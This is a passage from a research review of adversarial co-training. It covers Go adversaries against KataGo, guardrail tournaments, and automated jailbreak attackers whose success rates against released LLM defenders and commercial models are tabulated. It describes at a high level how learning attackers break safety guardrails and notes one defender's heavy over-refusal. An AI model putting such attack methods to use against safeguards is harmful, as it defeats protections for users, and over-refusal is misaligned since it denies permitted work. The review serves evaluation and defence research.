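Cross-play tests a defender against attackers from a different training run or method. These attackers may share a base model, seed prompts or judge with the defender's original opponents, so they may overlook the same weaknesses. They also learned to beat a different defender, so their failure to beat this one is only weak evidence that it is safe. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained alone against one frozen defender did better against that defender but worse against unfamiliar ones.

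The closest practical approximation to a best response is a new attacker trained against the finished, frozen defender, but that training can fail. Tseng and colleagues trained three Go adversaries that did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were supposed to beat. A later adversary beat all three versions, so the earlier results had overstated their strength.

### Attempts to harden KataGo

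KataGo's developer responded to the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which it appears. The hardened program never lost to the original adversary, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against it, the adversary won 92% of games. The extra training took 8% as much computing power as the defence. They also trained another adversary, which found an unrelated weakness and won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

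Tseng and colleagues next tried nine rounds of alternating training, similar to MAGIC's. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the new version of KataGo.

A tournament between all the versions suggested that the training was working. With at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo typically beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier adversaries. Simione and Nolfi call this kind of improvement historical progress, and there was no sign of serious forgetting.

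Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the final version, starting from an early checkpoint of the original adversary that had never played the eight intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits, after using less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender. The last adversary from the nine rounds also won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The tournament had correctly measured resistance to familiar opponents, but it did not show how easily a new one could win.

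Most of the successful adversaries used variations on the ring. The variations look minor to people, but KataGo seems to have learned to defend against them one at a time. This is strong evidence of overspecialisation, since KataGo has far more skill than it needs to avoid the trap and the rules of Go make judge exploitation impossible. The training still helped somewhat, because the final version was harder to beat than the original when it searched deeply.

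Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's type of neural network made it vulnerable to cyclic attacks. They trained a professional-level program with a different type, a vision transformer, and it lost to these attacks too. They suggest that self-play may be the cause, since an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning does little to make a program explore. That is plausible, but their experiments rule out only the network type as the cause.

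### Checkpoint tournaments in safety training

Several groups have run checkpoint tournaments for language-model safety, including those for MAGIC and GPT-Red described earlier. Man and colleagues ran another for FORK, which trains a guardrail, a model that approves or blocks each action an agent proposes. The attacker and guardrail learn by revising written instructions, while their weights stay fixed.

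Man and colleagues tested four attackers against five guardrails on the 65 pairs of tasks used in training. The average attack success rate was 51.0% against the initial guardrail, 36.5% against the second and 32.7% against the third, and it fell no further against the last two. The third attacker did best against the first three guardrails, the second against the fourth, and the fourth against the fifth. One pair of tasks changes an attacker's success rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so some of these differences could be noise. Still, the results gave Man and colleagues a reason to use the third guardrail instead of the last.

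Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger tournament in *DARWIN*. Their attacker builds a collection of attack strategies, while their guardrail, a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, trains on the attacks. They saved both at seven stages as the collection grew from 50 to 200 strategies. Later attackers did better against earlier guardrails, and later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage.

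They also tested the guardrails on kinds of attack they had kept out of training. The attacks' success rate against the co-trained guardrail fell from 54% to 26% over the run, whereas it ended at 49% against a guardrail trained on a fixed collection of 50 strategies. This is good evidence that training against a learning attacker improved the guardrail's defenses in general. But the test prompts did not adapt to the guardrail, so 26% is not a worst-case estimate.

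All four tournaments used the developers' own attackers. No outside group appears to have published one for a co-trained defender.

### DARWIN against released defenders

Qi and colleagues also tested their attacker on four defenders that earlier projects had released, and they report success rates above 90% against all four. Three of the defenders came from MAGIC. The fourth came from Lifelong Safety Alignment (LSA), which Paulus and colleagues call LifelongSA. LSA trains an attacker on records of successful jailbreaks and a defender on that attacker's prompts.

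These defenders had never trained against DARWIN, so this is a useful outside test. It is not fully independent, because two people worked on both DARWIN and MAGIC, and the DARWIN paper presents a competing defence.

The table adds three ordinary commercial models that Qi and colleagues attacked with the same budget. An attack stops at its first success, so dividing the success rate by the average number of queries gives the share of queries that succeeded.

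| Target | Success within 60 queries | Average queries used | Share of queries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen 7B | 100% | 2.79 | 35.8% |
| MAGIC, Qwen 14B | 100% | 6.25 | 16.0% |
| MAGIC, Llama 8B | 97% | 12.46 | 7.8% |
| LSA | 92% | 20.58 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.7% | 2.4 | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.7% | 18.4 | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.2% | 28.2 | 2.8% |

The figures for the commercial models come from HarmBench. Qi and colleagues don't specify which requests they used against the four defenders, so comparisons between the two groups are approximate.

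GPT-4o judged each response on a scale from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for a response that completely fulfils the harmful request, counted as success. This standard is strict, but an attacker with 60 attempts has many chances to receive a 5 by mistake. To check for this, Qi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rescore the recorded outputs from their main experiments, and DARWIN's success rates changed by at most one point. They report no such check for the four defenders, but judge errors are unlikely to explain rates this high.

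The number of attempts explains much more, especially for LSA. Paulus and colleagues had measured a success rate of 1.3% for LSA on HarmBench's fixed, disguised prompts. If every query had an independent 1.3% chance of success, at least one of 60 would succeed 54% of the time. At the 4.5% rate in the table, the figure would be 94%, close to the 92% that Qi and colleagues observed. LSA's defender therefore resists most individual attacks but not a persistent attacker. It is about as resistant as GPT-5.5 by this measure, but part of that resistance comes with the heavy over-refusal noted earlier.

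Wen and colleagues reported that 5.5% of HarmBench's prompts succeeded against MAGIC's smallest defender, but more than a third of DARWIN's individual queries succeeded. Repeated attempts can't explain the difference, because the second figure counts each query separately.

### What the missing baselines could show

The experiment on released defenders does not include the models from before safety training. In a survey of jailbreak research, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a defended model's attack success rate can be misleading by itself, and argue that researchers should measure how much safety a defence adds to the model's existing resistance.

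MAGIC's smallest defender was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Qi and colleagues' selection of attack strategies provides a partial baseline for it. They kept a strategy only if it succeeded at least 80% of the time against the original model on a separate set of harmful requests. If the conditions were comparable, MAGIC's training reduced the success rate of a single query from at least 80% to 36%. The defender may therefore have learned something that applied to unfamiliar attacks, but not enough to withstand several of them.

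This way of choosing strategies also put the Qwen defenders at a disadvantage, because the collection contained only attacks that worked on a closely related model. This disadvantage may be one reason the Llama defender lasted more than four times as many queries as the smaller Qwen defender.

The defenders' small size doesn't fully explain their failures, since DARWIN also broke GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on more than 90% of requests. The results show that co-training did not make these four defenders secure against an adaptive attacker with 60 attempts. They don't show that the defenders had overspecialised, or whether training on fixed data would have worked better or worse.

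### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would compare four versions of one base model: one with no further training, one trained on fixed attack prompts, one trained against a frozen attacker, and one trained against an attacker that is also learning. The experimenters would then train a fresh attacker against each version, using the same amount of compute, and report the attacker's success rate after 1, 10 and 60 queries. They would also measure over-refusal.

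If the co-trained version had overspecialised, it would do better than the other versions against its original attacker but not against a fresh one. If all four versions failed equally often on the first query, the training would have added little to the base model's resistance. If they differed on the first query but all failed by the 60th, the attack budget would explain most of the attackers' high success rates.

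Pahwa and colleagues made part of this comparison when they applied their method to jailbreaks. They tested different guards in front of the same model on 1,725 fixed prompts. The attack success rate was 36.0% with no guard, 9.2% with a guard trained on fixed data, 8.2% with one co-trained against a single attacker, and 4.6% with one co-trained in populations. The guard trained on fixed data achieved 85% of the reduction achieved by the guard co-trained in populations. A second judge ranked the guards in the same order, and the three trained guards refused harmless prompts at similar rates.

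They also tested their trained attacker against WildGuard, a guard trained on fixed data. The attacker's success rate against WildGuard rose from 12.4% to 27.8% during training, while the same prompts succeeded only 9.3% of the time against the co-trained guard. However, the co-trained guard had been trained against attackers from that run, an advantage it would not have against a new attacker.

Man and colleagues came closer with FORK, because their test attacker adapted to the guardrail's messages and ran on a model that was not used in training. The attacker had five attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once.

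| Guardrail | Attack success | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with a fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Untrained, with explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained against an attacker that did not learn | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Trained against a learning attacker | 31.1% | 68.4% |

The guardrail trained against a learning attacker was safer and more useful than the one trained against a frozen attacker. But the untrained guardrail with a fixed message was just as safe. Explanations help an agent recover from a blocked action, but they also help the attacker, and the training mostly removed that extra risk. Overall, the training therefore made the guardrail more useful at about the same level of safety. Each trained guardrail comes from a single run, so the 4.7-point difference in attack success could partly reflect chance.

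FORK trains written instructions for a guardrail, so its results may not apply to defenders whose weights change. For those defenders, nobody seems to have published the full comparison with fresh attackers. It need not take much compute relative to the original training, since in Go the fresh adversary needed less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender.
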